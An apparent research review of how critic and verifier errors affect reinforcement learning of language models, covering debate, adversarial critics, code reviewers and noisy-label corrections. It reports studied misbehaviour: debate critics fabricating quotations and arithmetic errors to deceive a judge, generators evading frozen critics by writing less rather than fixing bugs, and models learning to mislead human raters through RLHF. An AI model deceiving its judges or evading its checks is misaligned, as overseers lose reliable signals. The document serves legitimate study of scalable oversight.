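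Some real errors take more than the 150-word limit to explain. Even within the limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although accuracy remained stable.

### Fabricated quotations

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer solve most problems on its own. The critic's responses included made-up quotations from the solution, claims that the generator had misread the question, and accusations in capitals. These easily swayed the judge. With the critic, the weakened judge was less reliable than the normal judge with a critic, but its accuracy held up better than when it judged alone.

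Adding a rebuttal turn, in which the generator could answer the critic, helped further, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The rebuttal turn made no difference with the normal judge.

In the harshest test, which again used the weakened judge, the researchers told the generator to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The generator soon began solving the problems despite its instructions, presumably because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept fabricating arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions.

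### More false rejections, better answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent experiment in which the critic was much more successful at deceiving the judge. That experiment used the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The generator and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and one judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. The critic spoke twice, before and after the generator's rebuttal.

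The critic learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. It also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A judge as capable as the critic showed the same decline, but more slowly. Even so, the generator's accuracy on held-out problems kept rising. With the weak judge, debate training left the generator more accurate than training on the judge alone, but less accurate than training on true answers.

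This is the clearest case of a policy improving while false rejections increase, but it comes from a single random seed. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator could already solve most of these problems but was artificially limited by a 768-token cap on its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work within the cap.

### Choosing answers instead of training

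Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate without training any model. The 28 main problems covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers instructed the critic never to concede, so it raised false alarms about every correct solution. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the researchers then calculated which solution best-of-N sampling would pick.

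When the judge worked alone on programming problems, giving it more solutions to choose from led it to pick ones it rated higher but that were less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the effect on accuracy. Strengthening the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques improved accuracy almost no further. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest one mostly didn't. You would expect this if much of a critique's effect on the judge is random.

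One published example shows that a critique can be persuasive while getting little right. The problem asks how many moves a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the generator had guessed a formula from one sample case. A weak critique tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to fit, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A strong critique claimed that for a centre with two neighbours the true answer is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

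The formula is wrong, but so is the critique's calculation. The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and reaching the other then takes four more moves on average. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a miscalculation, and it might have accepted a similar one against a correct formula.

This method only picks among solutions that the generator already writes, so it can't show whether a policy would learn a trick, such as hedging or avoiding triggers, on one problem and use it on the next.

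### A critic that has to be right

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, changed how the critic is rewarded. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external validator checks the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. As long as the validator is reliable, false alarms therefore don't help the critic or hurt the generator.

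In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact instead reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when parts of the method are missing, using the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
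| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic stays frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trains with the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, J is zero, and the generator learned nothing useful. With a frozen critic, it learned to state fewer facts. Wu and colleagues regard the resulting gain as superficial, which seems a little harsh, since the biographies lost about eight wrong facts and only two correct ones. However, the generator also learned to evade the frozen critic. Soon about 81% of the facts this critic singled out were correct, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training.

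The same thing happened with code. The share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the share for a critic that was still being trained stayed above 39%. The generator escaped detection by simplifying its programs or writing less, without fixing the bugs.

Even the better critic was wrong in most of its critiques, but the validator rejected the false ones, so they did no lasting damage. Early in training on biographies, when the critiques were often trivial or mistaken, accuracy fell by about one point and then recovered.

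### Why did accuracy survive?

Kenton and colleagues had no validator, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable. One hypothesis is that the bluffs hit good and bad answers alike. Suppose a bluff makes the judge reject a share b of the answers it would otherwise have accepted, whether or not they are correct. Both acceptance rates then shrink by the same factor, and

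new J = (1 − b) × old J.

J stays positive unless every bluff works. The judge from earlier rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 50% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.45. If 30% of bluffs succeed, J falls to about 0.32. If 75% of answers are also correct, J/σ falls by almost half, so learning slows down but keeps its direction. Arcadia Alignment similarly says that a judge only needs to be informative on average for the generator to improve.

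The hypothesis also requires that bluffs succeed equally often against every style of correct answer. Otherwise, a style that bluffs succeed against more often would act as a trigger. Triggers are hard for the generator to avoid when the critic trains alongside it, because if the generator drops whatever drew the last complaint, the critic can complain about something else. Wu and colleagues' results support this part of the argument, since their generator learned to evade frozen critics. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, debate against a frozen critic did no better than having no critic.

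This is a problem for ordinary preference labelling. A critic that helps human raters usually stays fixed for a whole round of labels, so it is more like the frozen critics than the ones that adapted.

One alternative explanation is that the critic prevented more harm than it caused. Rewards for wrong answers ruined the generator in the runs without a critic, and a good critic can stop a judge from accepting such answers. Elasky and colleagues found that this works only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and here the model had become better at this than its judge.

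Mathematics may also have given the generator no way to avoid criticism by lowering the quality of its work. The judge's instructions tied its verdict to the final answer, and each problem has only one correct answer, so a generator that switched to a safer-looking method would still have had to reach it. Code and prose offer many more ways to reduce criticism at the expense of quality.

The published averages aren't enough to separate these explanations. Researchers would have to sort the correct solutions by method, length and style, see which kinds were most often rejected because of the critic's false critiques, and check whether those kinds became rarer during training.

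### How the generator responded

With a critic present, the generator did not develop the impersonation trick. It still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. When it had a rebuttal turn in front of the weakened judge, it adopted the critic's style, using bold type, capitals and accusations against its opponent.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to tolerate this kind of behaviour because developers would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate. They want the critic to attack as hard as possible and accept that it may lie. But they concede that the critic's crude attempts to sway the judge don't inspire confidence. The same weights learned to write both the solutions and the fabricated quotations, and the experiment didn't test whether the dishonesty carries over to other tasks.

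These results can't show whether the generator learned to hedge, because any solution without a final answer in the required format automatically received a negative reward. The generator could still have padded its solutions, since the word limits applied only to critiques and rebuttals, but Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, reward and the judge's reliability, not the length or defensiveness of solutions. Even longer solutions wouldn't have shown that training caused the padding. The generator was instructed to expect an opponent who would search for any error or omission, so it had a reason to write defensively before any training.

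One published solution does contain a plainly defensive passage. The problem asks for which x the numbers log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence. The generator correctly found 64 and 1/4, then separately ruled out x = 1, where the first term is zero, although its equation had already excluded that case. The critic objected that the solution had called its equation valid only when the first term isn't zero but then applied it to every case, and that the separate check contradicted this logic. The generator had prompted both complaints by treating zero as a special case, and the judge rejected them after working through the algebra.

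## Are false alarms worse than missed flaws?

Developers can usually reduce one kind of critic error by accepting more of the other. A critic told to report only what it is sure of raises fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws than one told to report everything it suspects. Researchers disagree about which kind of error developers should reduce when the reports will help train a policy.

The case for a sensitive critic is that rewarding a flawed output teaches the flaw, while rejecting a correct one mostly wastes a chance to learn. Some of the evidence above supports this: in code runs with the same Youden's J, false acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections, and in the arithmetic experiments only false acceptances made a policy collapse.

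The argument against false alarms is that a policy learns to avoid whatever the rejected outputs have in common, so its own outputs may become cautious or oddly written. False alarms also waste raters' time and reduce their trust in the critiques.

### OpenAI's answer to both

OpenAI takes the first side for training and the second for tools that people use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that the company trained as part of its Codex models. The reviewer reads a proposed change to a program, and it can search the rest of the code and run it. (Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the post credits as an influence but calls unsuitable for practical use.)

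For this reviewer, the team put precision first and accepted that it would miss some bugs, because programmers bypass a noisy tool. They want findings that maximise

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. Setting this to zero gives the lowest P at which a comment is worth making:

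P = (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 because the programmer starts to fix something that works. A bug that would waste an hour later is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 25/75 ≈ 33% sure it is real. For a bug that would waste ten hours, 4% is enough. A misspelt code comment that would waste 5 minutes of someone's time is never worth reporting, because checking the report takes longer than that even when the reviewer is right. The formula therefore also covers nitpicks, and Trębacz and colleagues note that a correct remark about style can have negative value.

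The post recommends the opposite for the automated checks used in training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and over-sensitive checks are acceptable. This fits the formula, since V is close to zero when nobody reads the reports. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer has to guess what the programmer intended.

But the post also warns that a model trained too heavily to satisfy such checks may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". This closely resembles the concern about false alarms in this literature, and it comes from a team that trains both the code writer and its reviewer. The post reports no experiment testing this.

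The team does watch for a related problem, Codex learning to get bad code past its own reviewer. Programmers revised the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. This comparison might expose a model that hides its bugs, but probably not one that puts needless guards around every line, because a reviewer tuned to report only serious problems has little reason to mention those guards.

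A critic that helps raters fits neither of OpenAI's two cases. Its reports affect training, which is a reason to make it sensitive, but a person has to read every one, so V is not zero.

### Two meanings of precision

Advice on this question often depends on the meaning of "precision", which differs for verifiers and critics because each field calls something different a positive. A verifier is precise if the answers it accepts are correct, while a critic is precise if the flaws it reports are real.

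Take the critic from the first worked example, which read 800 correct outputs and 200 flawed ones. It can double as a verifier if every output it doesn't flag counts as accepted. The second column shows what happens when the developer makes it more sensitive:

| | Flags 70% of flawed and 20% of correct outputs | Flags 90% of flawed and 40% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs that are correct (a verifier's precision) | 91% | 96% |
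| Flagged outputs that are flawed (a critic's precision) | 47% | 36% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Greater sensitivity raises one kind of precision and lowers the other, while J stays the same. A developer who reads "favour precision" in a paper on verifiers and applies it to a critic's false alarms will adjust the critic in the wrong direction.

Plesner and colleagues recommend raising a verifier's precision even if it then rejects more correct answers, which favours the sensitive critic. Their main evidence comes from two runs in which a language model predicted whether a program would pass each unit test. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one, Qwen3 4B, also passed a lot of wrong code. The policy trained with it peaked at a score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the larger verifier and 0.901 with real tests.

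This shows that a verifier that accepts too much wrong code gives a poor training signal. Neither verifier made many false rejections, so the result doesn't show that those do little harm. The smaller verifier was also about 15 percentage points less accurate overall, so the result equally supports maximising J. The grid of separate error rates can't show which error is worse, because its design treats the two symmetrically.

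Plesner and colleagues also suggest that false rejections might be tolerable because a policy that loses its reward for one correct solution has to try others, and many problems have several equally good ones. This holds for sorting a list but fails when the rejected solution was the best one, as with the well-tested external program in the earlier example.

Rad and colleagues recommend that developers estimate J early, because more training can't fix a reward with a J of zero or less. They add that false acceptances are "especially dangerous" at a given J. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between favouring precision and maximising J as an open disagreement. They also cite a verifier whose precision was only 25% to 39%. Using it to filter answers outright did harm, but using its verdicts only to adjust each answer's weight in a majority vote improved training on all 15 combinations of model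 and benchmark. The harm from an error therefore depends partly on how much influence the developer gives each verdict.

### Do missed flaws teach models to mislead?

The best-known evidence that missed flaws are dangerous with human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's outputs were correct. The tasks were answering questions about long stories (the QuALITY dataset) and solving programming problems (the APPS dataset). After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because they were studying ordinary RLHF, not trying to build a deceptive model.

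*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that much of the original paper's result may come from bugs. In the story task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that about 86–88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it scored an argument for answer A or B with nothing to check it against.

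A policy in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify a correct answer if the policy gave one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup.

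Chandna and colleagues' critique also has gaps. They reran only one of the two versions of the story task and none of the human evaluations. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain a model without the fault. They also attribute the rising reward and falling accuracy in the story task entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support that. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something else in the original setup must have contributed.

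Wen and colleagues defend the missing text as realistic because raters often have no time to read a long source. That is true of many raters, but a developer who wanted a policy to answer questions about a story would presumably let it read the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice, and I agree.

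The rerun suggests that, when choosing between critics, the information behind a reward matters more than whether the reward favors false alarms or missed flaws. A critic that raised more objections without access to the story would have had no basis for them. When the story was available, the policy could get more reward by being right, and it did. The case for sensitivity doesn't depend on Wen and colleagues, because the policy in Google DeepMind's debate experiments also learned to fool a judge that had no critic.

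Ordinary missed flaws can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with real unit tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of reward going to such programs did not grow in any of the three families tested, and in one it shrank. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this, because the tests still had a clearly positive J. Gupta and Joshi, summarizing the evidence on leaky tests, report that training reward was inflated by about 8 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

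The average hides a problem, though. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on particular tasks. The rest apparently went to programs that a stricter set of tests had wrongly rejected. So missed flaws, like false alarms, do most of their damage when they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Sensitive early, selective late

The better setting can change as the policy improves. Compare a selective critic, which rejects 80% of flawed outputs and 1% of correct ones, with a sensitive critic, which rejects 96% and 5%. (The rates are invented, and every flag counts as a rejection.) J is 0.79 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the advice to maximise J always picks the sensitive one. But the pace of learning under GRPO depends on J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

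| Policy's outputs that are correct | J/σ, selective | J/σ, sensitive | Wrong rejections, selective | Wrong rejections, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 1.82 | 1% | 5% |
| 80% | 2.11 | 2.16 | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 3.64 | 3.10 | 19% | 50% |

While half of the outputs are flawed, the policy learns about 13% faster with the sensitive critic. Once 95% of outputs are correct, it learns 15% slower with that critic, because half of the critic's rejections are now mistakes. The two critics are equally effective when roughly 83% of outputs are correct. As in the earlier comparison between raters with and without a critic, the reversal disappears if the algorithm doesn't divide by σ.

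Rad and colleagues' equations contain a stronger version of the same effect. If a checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. If it sometimes rejects correct answers, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t, so ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors by a factor of 10 instead of 100. This is evidence against Rad and colleagues' finding that false rejections are easier to tolerate, although they cite it as support. Their model was still wrong most of the time when their experiments ended, so the experiments never reached the stage where the difference would show.

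These calculations assume random errors. Suppose instead that one correct output in ten uses a certain approach, and that all of each critic's false alarms fall on those outputs. The selective critic then rejects 10% of them and the sensitive critic rejects 50%. In the earlier example with two approaches, the policy switched to the worse approach once the critic rejected about a fifth of the better approach's correct outputs. The sensitive critic is far above that threshold, while the selective critic is below it. A sensitive critic is therefore much safer if its extra false alarms are scattered than if it keeps making the same one.

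Human raters add another complication, because they react to a critic's record. Suppose they accept 90% of the selective critic's true flags, so that 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of flawed outputs get a bad label. The sensitive critic finds more flaws, but it also cries wolf more often. If raters get so used to dismissing it that they accept only 70% of its true flags, 67% of flawed outputs get a bad label, which is fewer than with the critic that found less. In this way false alarms can cause missed flaws. (Raters might instead give up checking and accept everything, in which case more false alarms get through.)

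Some training methods depend on accurate rejections and hardly use acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* describes a method that makes rejected answers less likely but doesn't reinforce accepted ones, on the grounds that passing a weak check proves little. The method also ignores any group in which every answer failed, since such a group doesn't show what to do instead.

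On olympiad problems, this method used a language model to check for errors. Its rejections were right about 96% of the time with one policy and 97% with another, but it caught only 13% and 9% of the wrong answers. That gives a J of about 0.12 and 0.09, which is terrible by the standards of most advice on verifiers. Both policies still made small gains from its few but reliable rejections. The smaller policy went from solving 73.8% of the problems within 16 attempts to 75.3%, slightly better than with GRPO (74.4%). The larger one went from 74.4% to 76.5%, slightly behind GRPO's 77.0%.

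A sensitive critic therefore makes most sense when the policy still makes many mistakes, complaints are easy to check automatically, and the false ones follow no pattern. The argument for a selective critic gets stronger as outputs improve and people have to read the complaints. Both conditions hold in preference labelling for a good model, so OpenAI's tolerance of over-sensitive training checks is a poor guide there.

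The tradeoff between false alarms and missed flaws may also shrink as critics improve. Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 both catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Giving the reviewer more computation per review mostly reduced false alarms.

### The comparison nobody has run

OpenAI had a way to test this with human raters in 2024. McAleese and colleagues tried four levels of a setting that makes CriticGPT's critiques longer and more sensitive. The trained critic quoted an average of two, three, four or five passages, depending on the level. They used the third level for most of their results, but didn't know which level was best for training.

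Finding out would take a separate round of labelling and training at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues called "prohibitively expensive". If each label took 50 minutes, as their contractors' reviews did, collecting 10,000 labels at each of the four settings, and another 10,000 without a critic, would take more than 40,000 hours of skilled work, before any training.

They assumed instead that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also noted that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce others, and new consistent biases in the labels could make RLHF worse. Such biases can't be detected by counting the bugs caught, because a critic can help raters find more bugs in flawed code while steering them away from some harmless feature of correct code.

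A smaller test could start with only the shortest and longest critiques, using the same prompts and number of labels for both. It would need both a weak policy and a strong one. If the arithmetic above is roughly right, the longer critiques should help the weak policy more, and the shorter ones should do better once most of the code is correct.

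## How can the damage be found and repaired?

A developer can look for damage from false alarms without running the full comparison that OpenAI found too expensive. The main tool is a fixed set of matched pairs of outputs, all known to be correct. One version in each pair contains the suspected trigger, such as `items[-n:]`, and the other does the same job without it, such as `items[len(items) - n:]`. Some raters judge the pairs with the critic's help and others without it. If the negative slice loses more often only among raters who use the critic, the critic's false alarms are getting into the labels.

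The pairs are easiest to build where a rewrite provably preserves meaning. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) used such rewrites to audit four widely used answer checkers. Each rewritten answer kept its mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection was false and nobody had to judge whether it was correct. For a summary or a piece of advice, experts would have to confirm that both versions are equally good.

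The more a trigger lowers an output's win rate, the fewer comparisons it takes to confirm the effect. In the earlier examples, a mild trigger lowered the win rate from 50% to 46%, which takes about 1,250 comparisons in each group of raters to confirm. A concentrated trigger lowered it to 10%, which 25 comparisons per group would reveal. These tests require someone to suspect the trigger first. To find unsuspected triggers, a developer could withhold the critic from a random share of ordinary labelling, fit separate reward models to the labels made with and without it, and read the correct outputs on which the two models disagree most.

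A very small sample can reveal labelling errors but can't reliably measure how common they are. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 answers that an earlier dataset had labelled as wrong and found that 8 (40%) were correct. When they checked the whole dataset, the share was 16.4%.

### Why an early measurement goes stale

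A random error rate stays the same during training, but a systematic error rate changes as the policy changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker that rejected English answers rejected nearly all correct answers at first and few by the end, although its rule never changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

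However, the rate can fall even if the critic has not improved. In the earlier concentrated example, all the false rejections fall on the 10% of correct outputs that contain a trigger, and the overall rate is 8%. If training cuts the trigger to 1% of correct outputs, the rate drops to 0.8% and the critic appears ten times better. On the fixed set, raters still mark down 80% of the outputs with the trigger. A developer needs both measurements to tell whether the critic has improved or the policy has learned to avoid the trigger.

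The gap between reward and true accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example with two coding approaches, true accuracy was 15 points above the reward at the start and 4 points above it at the end. The gap narrowed because the policy had switched to the worse approach. Developers therefore have to track accuracy itself, using tests, an answer key or expert judgments on held-out prompts. In an extreme example, Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, and its average reward was 149% higher than with a correct key, while its accuracy was lower.

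Changes in style are informative only among equally correct answers. On a set of competition problems, Zhu and Kang's policies wrote 1,343 tokens on average after training on correct labels and 932 after training on wrong ones. The second policy also solved fewer problems, so its shorter answers don't by themselves show that it had learned to say less to avoid criticism. A fairer test compares a policy trained with the critic's labels to one trained without them, using only prompts that both answer correctly, and measures how often each hedges, guards against impossible conditions or uses the trigger.

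### Correcting for known error rates

The cheapest repairs change the training calculation and leave the labels alone. They need the share of correct outputs that lose their reward, f, and sometimes the share of flawed outputs that earn one, g. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − g) / J.

For the invented raters with a critic, f is 0.08, g is 0.37 and J is 0.55, so an acceptance counts as 1.15 and a rejection as −0.67. The average score is then 0.92 × 1.15 − 0.08 × 0.67 ≈ 1 for a correct output and 0.37 × 1.15 − 0.63 × 0.67 ≈ 0 for a flawed one, the same averages that perfect raters would give.

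Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this kind of repair a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which reweights the policy's updates and needs only f. An accepted output can be given a weight of f and a rejected one a weight of f − 1. With f = 0.08, a correct output has an average weight of 0.92 × 0.08 − 0.08 × 0.92 = 0, and a flawed one has 0.37 × 0.08 − 0.63 × 0.92 = −0.55. On average, training pushes flawed outputs down and leaves correct ones alone, so the share of correct outputs rises. The value of g affects only the strength of the push.

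GRPO cancels a simple backward correction, because shifting and scaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. With one reward model, correcting only the rewards lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.5% to 72.8%, while the full correction raised it to 79.1%. Their largest gains with real reward models were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

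These corrections also need calibration data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems, about 1,500, and that still left J uncertain by about 0.11. Cai and colleagues keep their estimate of f current by having a small model recheck some rejected answers during training. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. In one test with false rejections that depended on format, the forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

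The format result is encouraging, but both corrections assume that every correct output is equally likely to be rejected. Suppose the 8% of correct outputs that are falsely rejected all contain a trigger, and only 20% of correct outputs with that trigger earn a reward. The backward correction gives correct outputs with the trigger an average reward of 0.2 × 1.15 − 0.8 × 0.67 ≈ −0.31, compared with 0 for flawed outputs. Without the correction, their average reward was only 0.17 below that of flawed outputs. The forward correction also penalizes them more than flawed outputs, giving them an average weight of −0.72.

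Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on errors that depended on the question. They replaced half of the reference answers in a mathematics dataset with a model's own mistakes and gave the algorithm the true error rates. Neither the correction nor any of four other modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all ended 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data. When a reference answer is wrong, grading against it rejects every correct answer and always accepts one particular mistake. An average error rate doesn't identify which questions are affected.

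Extra computation isn't a reliable substitute either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen models with deliberately wrong rewards and varying the number of answers per problem. Even much more computation did not recover the accuracy lost to the errors.

### Losses that expect wrong labels

Preference training has its own corrections. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two of them. Both assume that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. If L is the usual loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the two versions are

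conservative: (1 − ε)L + εL′

robust: [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

The conservative version, or label smoothing, makes the model less certain of every label. The robust version is unbiased, meaning its loss averaged over random flips equals the loss on the correct labels. However, the upper bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At ε = 40%, the factor is 5, and offsetting it takes 25 times as much data. Developers rarely know ε, so they tune it.

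Such losses work when the flips are random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reports that, with 40% of labels flipped, an unbiased loss raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 62.6% to 67.6%, as judged by three people on 100 prompts.

Neither loss above can remove a penalty on a trigger. In the concentrated example, the reward model learned a gap of −2.2 where the true gap was zero. With ε = 5%, the conservative loss shrinks that gap to −1.8, but it also shrinks every legitimate gap. The robust loss widens the gap to −2.8 because it treats some of the trigger's few wins as errors.

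Other methods try to identify the wrong labels. *PORT* (2026) reviews some that discard pairs with similar reward scores and others that give suspicious pairs less weight. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that estimates each label's chance of being reversed from the content of the pair. This fits false alarms better, since they also depend on content. But if raters believe the critic about a trigger 80% of the time, the correct labels for pairs with that trigger are in the minority and look like errors.

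*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one such method found and reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, doing better when the true preference was clearer. Almost all of its reversals were correct. No method could undo flips on close calls, which are the labels an occasional false alarm is most likely to reverse. Li and colleagues also found that existing methods struggle to detect errors tied to features.

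Correcting errors of this kind takes at least a few trusted labels. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generation, makes the same point about systematic biases in preference labels produced by a model.

### Mixing in a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues added trusted judgments to their arithmetic experiments on false acceptances by replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular steps. Where the faulty checker had made training plateau, using the correct one every tenth step mostly solved the problem, though the policy learned more slowly. Where training had collapsed, the correct checker was needed every second step.

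In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the correct checker.

False rejections would probably respond differently. A correct checker gives the same reward to a right answer with or without `\[`, so its rewards don't push the policy to restore the mark once the faulty checker has driven it out. Losing the brackets hardly matters, but losing the better of the two coding approaches matters more. That approach earned 0.08 less than the worse one under the critic but would earn 0.15 more under a correct check. If the training steps using the critic and those using the correct check simply average out, the correct check has to supply about 35% of the steps before the better approach earns more. This is inexpensive when a program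 does the checking and very expensive when experts do.

### Rechecking only what was rejected

False rejections can occur only among rejected outputs, so a developer can use trusted judgments more efficiently by checking those outputs. *TinyV* does this with a rule-based checker that judges every answer and a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the rejected ones. The earlier figure of 38.5% wrong rejections seems reliable, because Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if two larger models agreed it was, and a manual review of 200 of these answers found one mistake.

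Rechecking raised average accuracy by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another, and each training step took only about 6% longer. A version that reasoned before deciding was too slow to be practical. A recheck can only turn rejections into acceptances, so every mistake it makes rewards a wrong answer. This is the main risk, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper doesn't report how often it happens.

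The same risk decides whether rechecking helps with human labels. The invented raters judged 1,000 outputs with the critic's help and labelled 190 of them bad, 64 correct and 126 flawed. Suppose another person now rechecks those 190, and a bad label stands only if that person agrees with it. An unaided rater marks down 3% of correct outputs and 40% of flawed ones, as before. A rater who sees the critique accepts 40% of false flags and 90% of true ones. An expert who tests the critic's claim, for instance by running the code, upholds 10% of the wrong labels and 95% of the right ones. These are the results if each recheck is independent of the original judgment:

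| Who rechecks the 190 bad labels | Correct outputs still labelled bad | Flawed outputs still labelled bad | J | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 | 126 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| Rater without the critique | 2 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Rater with the critique | 26 | 113 | 0.53 | 1.55 |
| Expert who tests the claim | 6 | 120 | 0.59 | 1.78 |

The unaided rater removes nearly all the false rejections but also discards most of what the critic found. The labels are then less informative than if nobody had used a critic (J was 0.37 for raters working alone). Showing the critique to the second rater avoids this, but the figures in that row are optimistic because the 64 wrong labels come from false alarms that have already convinced one person and will probably convince the next more than 40% of the time. If they always do, the recheck removes no false rejections.

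The expert's effect on J is much larger than it looks if the false alarms share a trigger. Before the expert's recheck, training favoured flawed outputs over correct ones with the trigger. After it, those correct outputs earn a reward 92% of the time and flawed ones 40%. Formulas that rely on average error rates cannot reverse that preference.

Zhu and Kang provide the closest evidence that this kind of repair improves trained models. They took 600 database questions with reference queries written by people. One researcher proposed a correction where needed, another checked it, and they repeated this until the check passed. They fixed errors in 372 of the questions. Five models trained on the corrected set outperformed the same models trained on the original by 5.7% to 12.1%, while the forward correction brought no consistent gain over ordinary GRPO on the original data. A program computed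 the reward by comparing query results, so the study shows the value of repairing human-written reference queries but doesn't test repairs to preference labels.

To find wrong preference labels, a developer could have an expert recheck the comparisons in which the critic reported a serious flaw only in the rejected output. Rechecking every rejected output would mean rechecking every comparison, because each comparison has one. If the expert finds that the flaw doesn't exist, the preferred output may still be better for some other reason, so the expert has to compare the two again and should record a tie if they are equally good.

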